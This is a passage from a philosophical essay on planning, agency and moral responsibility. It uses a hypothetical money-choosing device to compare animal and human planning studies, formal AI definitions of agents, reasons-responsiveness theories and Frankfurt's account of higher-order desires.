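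To predict what would happen if it acted, a planner usually needs to know what each act would cause, but Drescher thinks considering only effects is sometimes too narrow. Assuming determinism, he considers a property that the universe had a billion years ago if and only if its state then leads, by the laws of physics, to his raising his right hand now. If he wants the universe to have had that property, he need only raise his hand. Doing so does not cause the past state, but he can rely on the connection between them.

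Drescher treats Newcomb's problem the same way. He recommends taking only the box that may hold the million, even when both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. A planner that predicted only what its acts would cause would take both. Drescher admits that he has no complete theory of the "if" he needs, so the second step of the algorithm is less definite than it looks. Both readings give the same answer when the choice involves 100 dollars from an ordinary payer.

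### Wasps, rats and people

The best tests for planning in animals change what an act leads to, or what its outcome is worth, without letting the animal learn a new response by trial and error. The experiment on the digger wasp *Sphex*, the most famous example of an animal that seems to follow fixed rules, doesn't quite meet this standard. Dennett and many others describe how the wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to the edge of her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, and then comes out to pull the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is in the burrow, she drags it back to the edge and goes in to look again. In the usual version, one wasp did this forty times.

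Fred Keijzer traced the story's history in 2013 and found that the wasps' behavior varied more than the story suggests. The naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who made the original observations, also reported that wasps at another site stopped inspecting after two or three rounds and dragged the cricket straight in. Later retellings left this out. Even a wasp that keeps inspecting might not be following a blind rule, since finding the cricket moved each time is some evidence that something is wrong near the burrow.

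Anthony Dickinson and Christopher Adams (1981) devised a much better test, outcome devaluation. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and gave them another kind regardless of what they did. Away from the lever, they made some rats ill after eating the pellets they had worked for and others ill after eating the free ones. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again but supplied no food. Rats pressed less than the others if they had an aversion to the pellets they had worked for.

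These rats had never pressed the lever and received a pellet they disliked. They had learned separately that pressing brings this pellet and that this pellet is now disgusting, and they seem to have combined the two as a planner would. The waiting device would fail a similar test, because it would still wait even if the later 100 dollars came in a currency that had since become worthless.

Rats can also fail this test. Adams (1982) found that rats trained with 500 rewarded lever presses, rather than 100, kept pressing after he had made the pellet unpleasant. Their pressing had apparently become a habit that the sight of the lever alone could trigger. It is doubtful that more practice has this effect on people. Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) reported five failed attempts to produce it in human volunteers.

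Studies of people often use a task that Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. A participant chooses between two symbols, A and B. Symbol A leads to the left-hand screen 70 percent of the time and to the right-hand screen otherwise, and B does the reverse. On the screen she reaches, she chooses again and may win money. The chances of winning change slowly during the task.

Suppose she thinks that the left screen pays 60 percent of the time and the right one 40 percent. A planner values A at 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54 and B at 0.46, so it chooses A. This time A leads to the right screen, the less likely outcome, and she wins. If she now raises her estimate for the right screen to 70 percent, A is worth 0.63 and B 0.67. A planner switches to B, even though A has just led to a win. A system that only keeps a running score of how well each symbol has done will raise A's score and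 choose A again. Researchers call this planning model-based and the running score model-free.

Daw and colleagues found that their 17 participants behaved partly like planners and partly like creatures of habit. This mixture may partly reflect confusion about the task. When Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare (2020) gave participants clearer instructions, the participants behaved almost entirely like planners. Thomas Akam and colleagues (2015) found that the task can also make habit look like planning, because a system that learns an elaborate enough set of habits can produce the pattern that researchers take as a sign of planning.

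A person is probably more than one kind of machine. *Willpower, Human and Machine* points out that evolution gave its author hunger, but he had to work out for himself that he could open the fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese. The essay tentatively identifies the "I" that exerts willpower with a planning part of the mind that competes with older instincts. Ainslie would disagree, since he thinks resolve comes from bargaining among ordinary motives. But both could accept that people sometimes act without planning to, as when someone finds her hand in a crisp packet.

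### Formal definitions of an agent

Several researchers in artificial intelligence have tried to turn the contrast into a definition that covers any system. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, in which we predict a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. They explain the same behaviour in two ways, as the output of a device that follows a rule linking inputs to outputs, and as an agent's fairly efficient pursuit of a goal. They give the two explanations equal starting odds, then use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each is given what the system did.

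They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Explanations that treated the triangle as a device allowed it to respond only to what was in front of it and to its own last move, while those that treated it as an agent allowed it to be heading for any of the balloons. The table shows how badly each kind of explanation fitted some of the triangle's paths. Each figure is minus the natural logarithm of the path's probability under that explanation, so a lower figure means a better fit.

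| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moving at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The triangle's direct path to the magenta balloon was over 900 times as probable under the agent explanation as under the rule explanation. The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn" fit the wall-turning path far better than a wish to avoid walls, which an observer might attribute to the triangle. Neither explanation fit random movement well.

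On this approach, a thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. We also learn more from it about how best to describe a system than about how the system works. In the experiments, the experimenters could dictate the triangle's moves, so its path could look like an agent's even when the triangle had no goal of its own. Orseau and colleagues accept a related consequence for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Its policy network plays well just by reacting to the board, without searching ahead, yet its simplest description by far is that it is trying to win.

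Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe might look as if it were trying to stop the water, even though it would not change if the pipe were wider. They therefore define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

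Their main illustration is a mouse on ice, with a square to its left and a square to its right. It reaches the side it aims for 75 percent of the time and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 percent. If the mouse aims right, it gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it aims left, with a probability of 0.3. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or makes the ice so bad that the mouse usually slips the wrong way, aiming left becomes more likely to get the cheese, and a mouse that knows about the change should aim left. The example is a mathematical model, but an experimenter can test a system in the same way by changing the link between act and outcome, letting the system find out, and seeing whether it behaves differently.

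To apply the recipe to the waiting device, suppose the payer secretly rewires its two buttons, so that the button for the later 100 dollars now delivers the 50. The device keeps pressing the same button, whereas a woman who knew about the rewiring would press the other one. But an engineer who had known about the rewiring in time would have built the device to press the other one too. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about a thermostat, which they say is an agent only when considered together with the process that designed it. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

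Neither definition requires a model of the world, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that any sufficiently capable and flexible agent must have one. They consider agents that act on a given goal, which can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer. If an agent achieves each of these goals nearly as often as the best possible agent would, its behaviour reveals how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

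The proof shows how to extract these probabilities by setting the agent either-or goals and seeing which half it pursues. Suppose we want to know how often some act succeeds. We can ask the agent to bring about either at most three successes in ten tries or more than three, then move the cut-off to four, and so on. A competent agent goes for the likelier half each time, so the point at which it switches tells us roughly what the probability is. If the true probability is P, and the agent's success rate falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction δ, the error in our estimate is no larger than

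√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.22 for goals with 11 sub-goals and 0.07 for goals with 101. An agent that can carry out longer plans must therefore reveal more about the world through its behaviour.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities, and that the agent can see the full state and get from any state to any other. The last assumption excludes irreversible mistakes, such as stepping off Drescher's cliff. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 possible acts, Richens and colleagues could still recover a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that the conclusion also holds when the agent can see only part of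 the state.

The theorem doesn't cover agents that only ever have to reach a goal with their next act, or the waiting device, which can't take on new goals. It shows that a general agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model but, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the agent uses that information to plan.

David Abel, one of Richens's co-authors, and other colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that whether a system is an agent depends on a frame of reference, which includes where an observer draws the system's boundary and what she counts as its goal. For example, the answer can change if the boundary around the thermostat is moved to include its designer. Whether a system adapts also depends on the frame. When a planner learns that someone has swapped the buttons, it presses a different one, but its program stays the same. An observer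 who treats the news as just another input will see a single, unchanging policy.

This kind of relativity still allows a right answer once we fix the frame of reference, as when we ask whether a passenger on a train is moving. If we draw one boundary around the woman alone and another around the waiting device alone, she would adapt to the swapped buttons and the device would not.

### A table that imitates a planner

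Block's enormous lookup table, which behaves exactly as the woman would, is a more serious problem for these definitions. If its entries covered whole histories and not just the present moment, it would stop pressing a lever for food that it had "learned" was bad. Orseau and colleagues' method would favour describing it as an agent, because the woman's goals are far quicker to state than the table's entries. And if the table could take on enough different goals, Richens and colleagues' theorem would apply, so the table would contain a world model, spread across its entries.

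No one could build Block's lookup-table machine. If each day brings twenty facts that may be true or false, a table covering every possible month would need an entry for each of about 4 × 10^180 histories, and the observable universe contains only some 10^80 atoms. So when a creature copes sensibly with a very wide range of new situations, we can be fairly sure that it isn't looking up the answers. Block's argument still holds, because he was asking what thinking is, and for that question the machine only has to be possible in principle.

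Kenton and colleagues give the most helpful reply. Whoever filled in the table had to work out what the woman would do in each case, and would have filled it in differently if acts had different effects. On this view, the table and its author together are an agent, which seems right.

To find out whether a system is considering alternatives now or relying on something that did so earlier, we have to look inside it. Adam Johnson and David Redish (2007) recorded from place cells in rats' brains, which usually fire according to where the rat is. When a rat paused at a fork in a maze, the cells briefly fired as if the rat were running down one branch and then the other. A lookup table would have no comparable activity to record. This is about as close as anyone has come to watching an animal consider its options, although the recordings don't prove that the rat compared what it expected to find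 at the end of each branch.

### Planners follow rules too

"Perform the act with the highest value" is also a rule. A planner that can't examine or change this rule fits the definition of a fixed rule-follower just as well as the waiting device does, so the contrast between them may seem to disappear.

The objection is correct that Drescher's choice machine follows a rule, but that rule refers to the predicted consequences of the machine's acts. This was enough to make it take the 50 dollars when the payer was likely to go bankrupt, and it didn't need a patch for train fares. Two rule-following systems can therefore differ greatly in the situations they can handle.

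It would also be unreasonable to demand a planner with no fixed procedure. A more sophisticated one could plan how to plan, for instance by deciding whether a problem deserves five seconds or an hour, but it would need some procedure for deciding that. Lewis Carroll made a similar point about logic in "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895). The Tortoise accepts the premises of a simple argument but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles adds another premise, that the conclusion follows from the others. Then he asks for another premise to connect that one, and he can go on asking forever. At some point a reasoner has to draw the conclusion. The woman is in the same position. She can question many of her ways of thinking, but not all of them at once, because she has to use some of them to question the rest.

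The objection is stronger when applied to the planner's values. The engineer who sets U(o) for each outcome has as much influence over the planner as the engineer who chose 1.5 had over the waiting device. Suppose the woman has promised to bring home 50 dollars tonight, and her planner assigns value only to money. It may accurately predict that her family will be hurt if she comes home with nothing, but it will still wait for the 100 dollars because their being hurt does not change the sum.

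## Responsiveness to reasons

The engineer could make the planner account for the family's feelings by subtracting 60 dollars from the value of any outcome that hurts them. Waiting for the 100 dollars would then be worth 40, so the planner would take the 50. The woman would also take the 50, because she promised, but it isn't obvious that her family's feelings have become a reason for the planner in the way they are for her.

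Many things change what a system does without being reasons for doing it. Coffee spilled into the waiting device may make it take the 50 dollars, and a bad night's sleep may leave the woman too impatient to wait. A reason, such as a bill due tonight, is a consideration that counts for or against an act. If the woman treats the bill as a reason, it can also count in other decisions, such as whether to eat out, and it stops counting once she learns that her sister has paid it. Tiredness affects her whether or not she knows about it, and she wouldn't cite it as a reason to take the money.

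In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza base a theory of moral responsibility on the ability to respond to reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers regard the theory as the gold standard for contemporary compatibilism. On this theory, a person is responsible for an act only if she has guidance control over it, which means that the act comes from a mechanism that is her own and that responds moderately well to reasons. The mechanism is her own, roughly, if she has taken responsibility for acting on it. Fischer uses "mechanism" to mean only the way an act comes about, for instance through ordinary deliberation.

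### Control without alternatives

Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, explains guidance control with two cars. In the first, he steers right and could have steered left. In the second, he steers right in exactly the same way, but the steering has a fault he doesn't know about, and the car would have gone right even if he had turned the wheel left. He lacks regulative control of the second car, the power to make it go somewhere else, but he still guides it. He would not have been guiding it if he had sneezed and jerked the wheel.

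The driver could at least have tried to go left. In 1969, Harry Frankfurt described a case that seems to remove even this alternative. Suppose Jones is deciding whether to shoot Smith. Black wants Smith dead and has a way to control Jones's brain. If Jones shows any sign of deciding against it, Black will make him shoot. But Jones decides to shoot for his own reasons, and Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black there.

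Fischer doesn't want our standing as responsible agents to "hang on a thread". He thinks that if physicists found that the laws of nature fix events with 100 percent probability rather than 99, this shouldn't change whether anyone deserves blame. Fischer (2010), in *Replies*, explains that Frankfurt's case supports his view only indirectly. If a mere lack of alternatives doesn't excuse Jones, it is puzzling why a lack of alternatives due to determinism would excuse anybody. Determinism might rule out responsibility in some other way, but Fischer has looked for a strong argument that it does and found none.

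Randolph Clarke pointed out that Black plays no part in bringing about the shooting, whereas in a deterministic world the causes that produce an act also make it inevitable. Fischer accepts this difference, but he thinks it would be like magic if two things that separately excuse nobody could excuse people in combination. His argument isn't decisive, since two drugs can each be harmless alone and dangerous together. Fischer allows that such a combined effect is possible but finds it implausible.

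Robert Kane and David Widerker made a more damaging objection to the example itself, now known as the dilemma defence. To know when to step in, Black needs an earlier sign of what Jones will decide, such as a blush. If the sign is completely reliable, something before the decision already settled it, and a libertarian, who thinks that such decisions are not free, has no reason to agree that Jones is responsible. If the sign is not completely reliable, Jones might give no warning and still decide not to shoot, so he had an alternative after all.

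Several philosophers have tried to design a case that avoids both problems. In Derk Pereboom's case, a man named Joe is considering an illegal tax deduction. He can decide against it only if he first pays a certain amount of attention to the moral reasons, and even then he might cheat. A device in his brain would make him cheat if he paid that much attention. He doesn't pay that much attention, and he decides to cheat, although nothing determined that he would.

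Joe could still have paid more attention. Fischer dismisses some alternatives as "flickers of freedom". He argues that if someone is not responsible for an act, adding the possibility of blushing can't make him responsible. This seems right about blushes, but Joe could have paid attention on purpose. Pereboom answers that Joe had no idea that paying more attention would have spared him the blame.

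The dilemma defence shows that Frankfurt's original story cannot by itself persuade a libertarian, and probably no later version can either. But libertarians need not reject the rest of the theory. Coates and Swenson (2012) note in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* that an incompatibilist could also accept responsiveness to reasons as one requirement among others.

### How much responsiveness is enough

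With Black standing by, no reason could have stopped Jones from shooting, so Jones himself may not seem responsive to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza therefore look at the mechanism that actually led to the shot, which was Jones's own deliberation. They hold it fixed and ask what it would have produced if the reasons had been different and Black had not intervened. If Jones would then have held his fire on learning that the police were watching the house, his deliberation was responsive to at least that reason.

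They consider three standards. A mechanism is strongly responsive if, whenever there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent would recognise that reason, choose accordingly and act on the choice. This standard is too strict, because anyone who acts against a sufficient reason fails it, such as a man who spends the rent on a coat knowing that he shouldn't, and these are the people we most want to hold responsible.

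A mechanism is weakly responsive if there is at least one possible situation in which the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini 2008) gives an example that shows this condition is too weak. Someone buys a concert ticket for 50 dollars. He would have seen that 5 million dollars was too much to pay, but not that 6 million was. If he can't explain this, we should doubt that he understands prices at all, even though he would have turned the ticket down at 5 million, which is enough for weak responsiveness.

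Fischer and Ravizza settle on a middle standard, moderate responsiveness, which sets separate requirements for recognising reasons (receptivity) and acting on them (reactivity). Receptivity must be regular, meaning that the reasons the agent would recognise must include some moral ones and form a pattern that makes sense to an outsider who knows her values and beliefs. Reactivity can be weak, requiring only one possible situation in which she acts on a sufficient reason to do otherwise.

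The standard is lopsided because Fischer and Ravizza think that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. The man with the coat saw that he should pay the rent, and he has acted on such reasons before, so he had the ability he needed and failed to use it. Someone who can't see a reason has a much better excuse.

### Testing the waiting device

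The waiting device does surprisingly well on part of this test. When offered 50 dollars now, it rejects every later sum below 75 dollars and every wait of more than seven days. Anyone who knew its rule would understand this pattern, and its choices are more consistent than most people's choices about money.

But suppose the payer stole the 100 dollars from a friend of the woman's, or a child needs the 50 dollars today. The device waits in both cases, because neither theft nor need can affect its rule's output. It is therefore not receptive to moral reasons, and Fischer and Ravizza require some receptivity to them.

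The engineer could add an input that registers whether money is stolen and a line that turns stolen money down. The device would then give the right answer about the theft. But the woman would also tell her friend and be slower to trust the payer next time. If she then heard that the friend had lent the payer the money and asked her to collect it, she would take the 100 after all. The engineer could write a line for each of these responses, as she did for train fares.

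Coates and Swenson think receptivity comes in degrees, and that one mechanism can have more of it than another either by being sensitive to a wider range of reasons or by handling them in a more understandable way. Their character Tara notices things about wine that most of us miss, while Jared, whose parents didn't emphasise manners, misses reasons of etiquette. They also compare two robbers, 14-year-old Alexandra and 37-year-old Davis. Both would have left the shop alone if they had noticed a security camera, so they react to reasons about equally well. Alexandra is less to blame because she doesn't yet appreciate moral reasons as fully as an adult. (Fischer and Ravizza, by contrast, treat responsibility itself as all or nothing and let only blame vary.)

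If breadth is a matter of degree, the waiting device might be at the bottom of the same scale as Alexandra and Davis. Each new line would move it up a little. Block's lookup table, which copies the woman's response to every possible situation, would be as high on the scale as she is. Anyone who thinks the table doesn't recognise theft as a reason must therefore mean more by "recognise" than giving the right responses in a sensible pattern. Fischer and Ravizza's definition doesn't explain what more is needed.

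A plausible further requirement is that all the responses come from a single understanding of what stealing is. The woman doesn't need a separate instruction to tell her friend, because she knows that the friend has lost something that was hers. A device with a separate line for each response will probably make a mistake eventually, as the patched device did over the train fare. On this view, breadth is a matter of degree, but a difference in breadth usually indicates a difference in how the responses are produced.

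### Which mechanism has to respond

To apply the theory, we have to say which mechanism produced an act, and this can be hard. Coates and Swenson imagine that your friend Marcia promised to meet you at the airport but was depressed and couldn't get off the couch. They take the mechanism to be her depressed practical reasoning. How responsive she was depends on how we describe that mechanism. If we call it simply practical reasoning, it would have got her to the airport on most days, but if we specify a depression as severe as that afternoon's, very little would have moved her.

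Fischer and Ravizza rely on our ability to tell mechanisms apart in clear cases. This is enough to distinguish Jones's deliberation from Black's interference with his brain, but it doesn't help with Marcia.

Carl Ginet proposed doing without mechanisms and asking whether the agent as she actually was, with all the dispositions she had at the time, would have recognised and acted on a suitable range of reasons. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, welcomes the idea but suspects that the old problem will return, because we would have to say which changes leave "the agent as he actually was" in place. Ginet's proposal at least starts from the familiar question of what a person was like at a particular time.

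Carolina Sartorio (2016) argues that a theory of this kind needs no mechanisms, because an act has more causes than we usually notice. Jones shot Smith partly because of the reasons he had and partly because other reasons were absent, such as the presence of police outside. If these absences are among the causes of the shooting, his sensitivity to reasons is part of what actually happened. This view requires us to accept absences as causes, and it is difficult to do so without accepting far too many. If a plant dies because its owner didn't water it, the neighbours' failure to water it seems to count as a cause too.

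### The man who would leave only in a fire

Alfred Mele's example of Fred challenges the claim that one reaction is enough for responsibility. Fred's fear of leaving home is so strong that he has not gone out for ten years, and he has just missed his daughter's wedding. He is even more afraid of fire. If his house had been burning, he would have left it and gone to the wedding. He therefore reacts to a sufficient reason to go out in at least one possible situation, so the theory counts him as responsible for staying in. Mele doubts that he is, assuming that Fred is not to blame for having the phobia.

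Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, answer that Fred is responsible but not necessarily blameworthy. People can be responsible for acts that deserve neither praise nor blame, and Fischer and Ravizza wouldn't be inclined to blame Fred. They call him responsible to distinguish him from someone with a truly irresistible urge, or someone whose brain another person is controlling. That difference is real, but calling Fred "responsible for missing the wedding" seems an odd way to express it.

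The example also casts doubt on the idea that reactivity is all of a piece, so that a mechanism that reacts to one reason to act differently can react to any. Fred's flight from a burning house is very little evidence that a wedding invitation could have moved him. One could reply that panic is a different mechanism from the one that kept him at home, so the fire doesn't show that the original mechanism can react to anything. But that reply preserves the verdict about Fred by relying on the distinction between mechanisms, which is itself in dispute.

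By 2006, Fischer was open to a stricter condition. He suggested "spheres of responsiveness", in which reactions to very remote situations might not count, though he left open where the boundary should be. Michael McKenna has proposed requiring more than one possible reaction, but in a narrower pattern than receptivity requires. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* argues that responsibility requires much more control than Fischer and Ravizza ask for.

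Coates and Swenson treat reactivity as a matter of degree as well. They compare Marcia with Thomas, who also left you at the airport, but because one of his favourite films was on television. A slightly duller programme would have got Thomas off the couch, whereas Marcia might have needed a fire or an offer of a million dollars. They measure how hard it was for each to act otherwise by how different the world would have had to be, and conclude that Marcia is less to blame. By this measure Fred would be barely responsible, which seems about right.

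Distance between possible worlds is an awkward measure of difficulty, though. Suppose a candle beside Fred's curtains nearly fell over on the morning of the wedding. A small change would then have set his house on fire, but he would have found it no easier to leave for his daughter's sake. Coates and Swenson could reply that only differences in the causes of the act matter, as they say about Frankfurt cases, and that a fire in the room greatly changes what moves someone to leave. With that restriction, their proposal handles Fred better than the original theory does.

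The waiting device has the opposite problem from Fred, who sees that he has reason to go to the wedding but can't act on it. The device's failures are all failures of receptivity, because it always acts on whatever its rule registers and never waits while recognising that it ought to take the 50.

### A blind spot for one reason

An agent can be regularly receptive to reasons and still be unable to recognise a particular one. Todd and Tognazzini describe Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony can recognise that slapping Jessica or Brian would hurt them and that this is a reason not to do it. Inexplicably, he can't recognise this about you. Everyone misses some reasons, and Tony's overall pattern of recognising them seems regular enough, so the theory implies that he is responsible for slapping you, even though he couldn't see why he shouldn't.

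Fischer and Ravizza could say that Tony's pattern is too strange to count as regular. But then he wouldn't be responsible for slapping Jessica either, even though he knows that her pain matters.

They might instead deny that anyone could be like Tony. If your friend admits that breaking a promise to Jim was wrong because it was a promise, but claims he can't see why a promise to Jill should matter, you would probably think he was being obstinate or lying. Todd and Tognazzini find this reply attractive, but a similar problem remains. Tony could be blind to pain as a reason altogether and see every other kind. If pain is the only reason against the slap, he still can't see that reason.

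Their preferred solution is to add a condition that the mechanism must be able to recognise the particular reason against the act that was actually present. A device that allowed for bankruptcy, fares and unpaid bills but could not register theft would fail this condition when the 100 dollars was stolen, however well it did in other cases. The condition also makes breadth less important in itself. Being receptive to a broad range of reasons makes a person more likely to be able to recognise whichever reason comes up, but for any one act the condition requires only that she could have recognised the reasons against that act.

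Tying blame to responsiveness to reasons may excuse too many people. Coates and Swenson consider the objection that some bigots seem unaware of any moral reason to treat everyone equally, yet hardly seem less blameworthy for it. One answer is that a bigot who doesn't see such a reason may still be able to see it. He may know people whose lives contradict what he believes about them and prefer not to think about it. In practice, he is often very hard to tell from someone who can't see the reason.

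### The ability to see what is true and good

Susan Wolf puts this ability at the centre of her account in *Freedom within Reason* (1990). She thinks a responsible agent must be able to act in accordance with "the True and the Good", which requires being able to see what is true and what matters. Fischer and Ravizza ask whether an agent's pattern of reasons makes sense given her values and beliefs, and Wolf also asks whether the agent can get those values right.

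Wolf's best-known example, from 1987, is JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator. JoJo admires his father, grows up to be like him, and has people imprisoned or tortured on a whim. He is glad to be this sort of person. He responds to many reasons, and might spare a prisoner whose death would start a revolt. But Wolf thinks he is not responsible for the wrong he does, because his upbringing has left him unable to see that it is wrong. Many readers find this argument persuasive but are still reluctant to excuse him.

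On Wolf's account, blame requires an ability to do otherwise, but praise does not. Suppose the woman sees that a child needs the 50 dollars today and finds it unthinkable to hold out for the 100. Wolf would say that she deserves full credit for helping, because being able to act against good reasons wouldn't make her any freer. But if someone is psychologically incapable of seeing the child's need or of acting on it, Wolf thinks it would be unreasonable to blame them.

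Jones is an awkward case for this asymmetry because he seems blameworthy for doing something terrible even though he has no alternative. Wolf could reply that Black's presence does not affect Jones's ability to see that shooting Smith is wrong. This seems right, but it makes Jones's responsibility depend on his ability to recognise and respond to reasons, which brings Wolf closer to Fischer and Ravizza.

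Wolf also has to explain how anyone could do otherwise if determinism is true. She argues that physical events could be fully determined without a person's psychology determining what that person does. Critics who think the laws of physics rule out every other act will not accept that this leaves a real alternative.

Her demand is harder for the waiting device to meet than theirs. Even if the engineer found a rule that always gave the morally right answer, the device could not understand why the answer was right. If the rule were wrong, the device could not detect the error.

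### Huckleberry Finn

A person may be able to see what matters without having a correct opinion about it. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck accepts what he has learned about slavery, so he thinks he is helping to steal Jim from his owner and sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. But when two men looking for runaways ask who is on the raft, he says his companion is white and lets them believe there is smallpox on board. Afterwards he feels that he has done wrong and that he is too weak to do right.

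Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck deserves moral credit. As they travel together, Huck talks with Jim about hopes and fears and increasingly sees him as a person like himself. It is right to protect Jim because he is a person, and Huck responds to this reason even though he never concludes that it is one and would deny it if asked.

The novel suggests that Huck is responding to Jim's humanity when he lies, and doesn't just have a soft heart. If he would have lied just as readily for a murderer who looked frightened, it would be fair to say that sympathy caused the lie without his responding to any reason, much as tiredness might cause the woman to take the 50 dollars. But earlier in the novel he plays a trick on Jim, sees how much it has hurt him, and apologises, although he has grown up believing that a white boy owes no such apology. Jim's humanity affects what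 Huck does in quite different situations, as we would expect if it were guiding him.

If Arpaly is right, someone can recognise a reason without judging that it is one. This loosens Fischer and Ravizza's idea of receptivity and makes it harder to distinguish a reason from a mere cause. It also means that the waiting device's failure to reflect on whether theft matters isn't enough to explain what is wrong with it. When Huck lies to the two men to protect Jim, he thinks he ought to turn Jim in. He protects him because he has noticed what Jim is like, whereas the device can't notice anything about the friend whose money it accepts.

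## Reflection and endorsement of one's own motives

Huck Finn protects Jim out of sympathy and then wishes he had been strong enough not to. He has acted on a good motive that he doesn't endorse. Many philosophers think that a fully free agent can not only respond to reasons but also consider her own motives and judge whether she wants to act on them.

### Desires about desires

The best-known theory of this ability comes from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt calls a desire to do something, such as to eat or to wait for 100 dollars, a first-order desire. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. He imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew what craving was like. The doctor wants to crave the drug, but he doesn't want to take it and may even arrange things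 so that he can't.

Other second-order desires concern which desire a person acts on. A man with a deadline may want to act on his desire to concentrate rather than his desire to read the news. Frankfurt calls the desire that moves someone to act that person's will. He calls wanting a particular desire to be one's will a second-order volition. The woman with the 100-dollar offer has one if she wants to act on her desire for the larger sum rather than her desire for cash tonight.

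Frankfurt calls a creature that has first-order desires but no second-order volitions a wanton. A wanton does not care which of his desires moves him. Frankfurt counts very young children and all nonhuman animals that have desires as wantons, and thinks adults sometimes act like them. A wanton may reason carefully about how to get what he wants, but he never considers whether he wants to want it.

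Frankfurt thinks second-order volitions are essential to being a person. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, this is a bit stipulative, since most of us would still call an adult without them a person. But we can distinguish agents who have second-order volitions from those who don't without settling who counts as a person.

He illustrates it with three drug addicts, all of whom have the same irresistible craving:

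- The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants his desire to refrain to win. It always loses.
- The wanton addict may have the same two desires, and he may plan cleverly to get the drug, but he doesn't care which desire wins.
- The willing addict is delighted with his condition. If his craving began to fade, he would try to revive it.

The unwilling addict wants the drug, since otherwise he wouldn't be an addict, as Christian Rostbøll (2004) notes in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*. He also wants not to take it. The wanton's desires may conflict too, but the unwilling addict sides with his desire not to take the drug. He can therefore sensibly say that the force that makes him take it is not his own, even though it is his own desire.

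Frankfurt reaches a more surprising conclusion about the willing addict, whose will is not free because the craving would win whatever he thought of it. The addict still takes the drug of his own free will, and may be morally responsible for taking it, because he also wants the craving to move him. Much like Black in Frankfurt's story about Jones, the addiction guarantees the result without fully explaining it.

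Frankfurt's theory also explains why people deny that animals have free will, which agent causation does not. Chisholm's account of agent causation implies that people perform a small miracle whenever they freely move a hand, and Frankfurt remarks that it gives us no reason to deny that rabbits can do the same. Frankfurt's theory also doesn't depend on whether determinism is true, since past causes might have given a person exactly the will she wants.

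### Whether the waiting device is a wanton

The waiting device has no second-order volitions, but it may not be a wanton either, because a wanton has first-order desires and it is doubtful that the device has any. Its lack of feelings doesn't settle whether it has desires, because Frankfurt uses "want" so broadly that someone can want a thing without feeling anything or knowing that she wants it. *Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) also counts virtually anything that motivates an intentional action as a want. We could therefore try saying that the device wants large sums and dislikes long waits.

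But the device does almost nothing else that a creature with those wants would do. The wanton addict looks for another way to get the drug if he has difficulty getting it, whereas the device doesn't try anything else if the button for the 100 dollars jams. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) describes an insect that keeps changing course to escape his hand. He thinks it behaves intelligently, although it can't deliberate. The device doesn't adapt even as much as the insect does, so it is probably something simpler than a wanton.

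Drescher's planner is a better candidate for a wanton. It would look for another route to the money, but it never considers whether money is worth wanting. It would be a rational wanton if the values an engineer types into it can count as desires.

In the same lectures, Frankfurt claims that creatures without reflection can't make decisions. He argues that to decide is to make up one's mind, which requires a mind that can divide itself and then reunite. In 1971 he had allowed that some animals appear to decide on the basis of prior thought. The earlier position is easier to defend, because a rat that pauses at a fork in a maze and anticipates each branch seems to have something to decide, even if it never thinks about its desires.

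### Why the higher desire should speak for the person

Suppose the woman decides that her patience is a fussy habit she picked up from a thrifty mother, and wishes she were more spontaneous. She wants to wait, but she also wants not to act on that desire. Frankfurt's theory implies that the wish to be spontaneous represents what she really wants, because it is a higher-order desire. It isn't obvious why its order should settle this, since the wish may be a passing mood and her patience may be one of her most stable traits.

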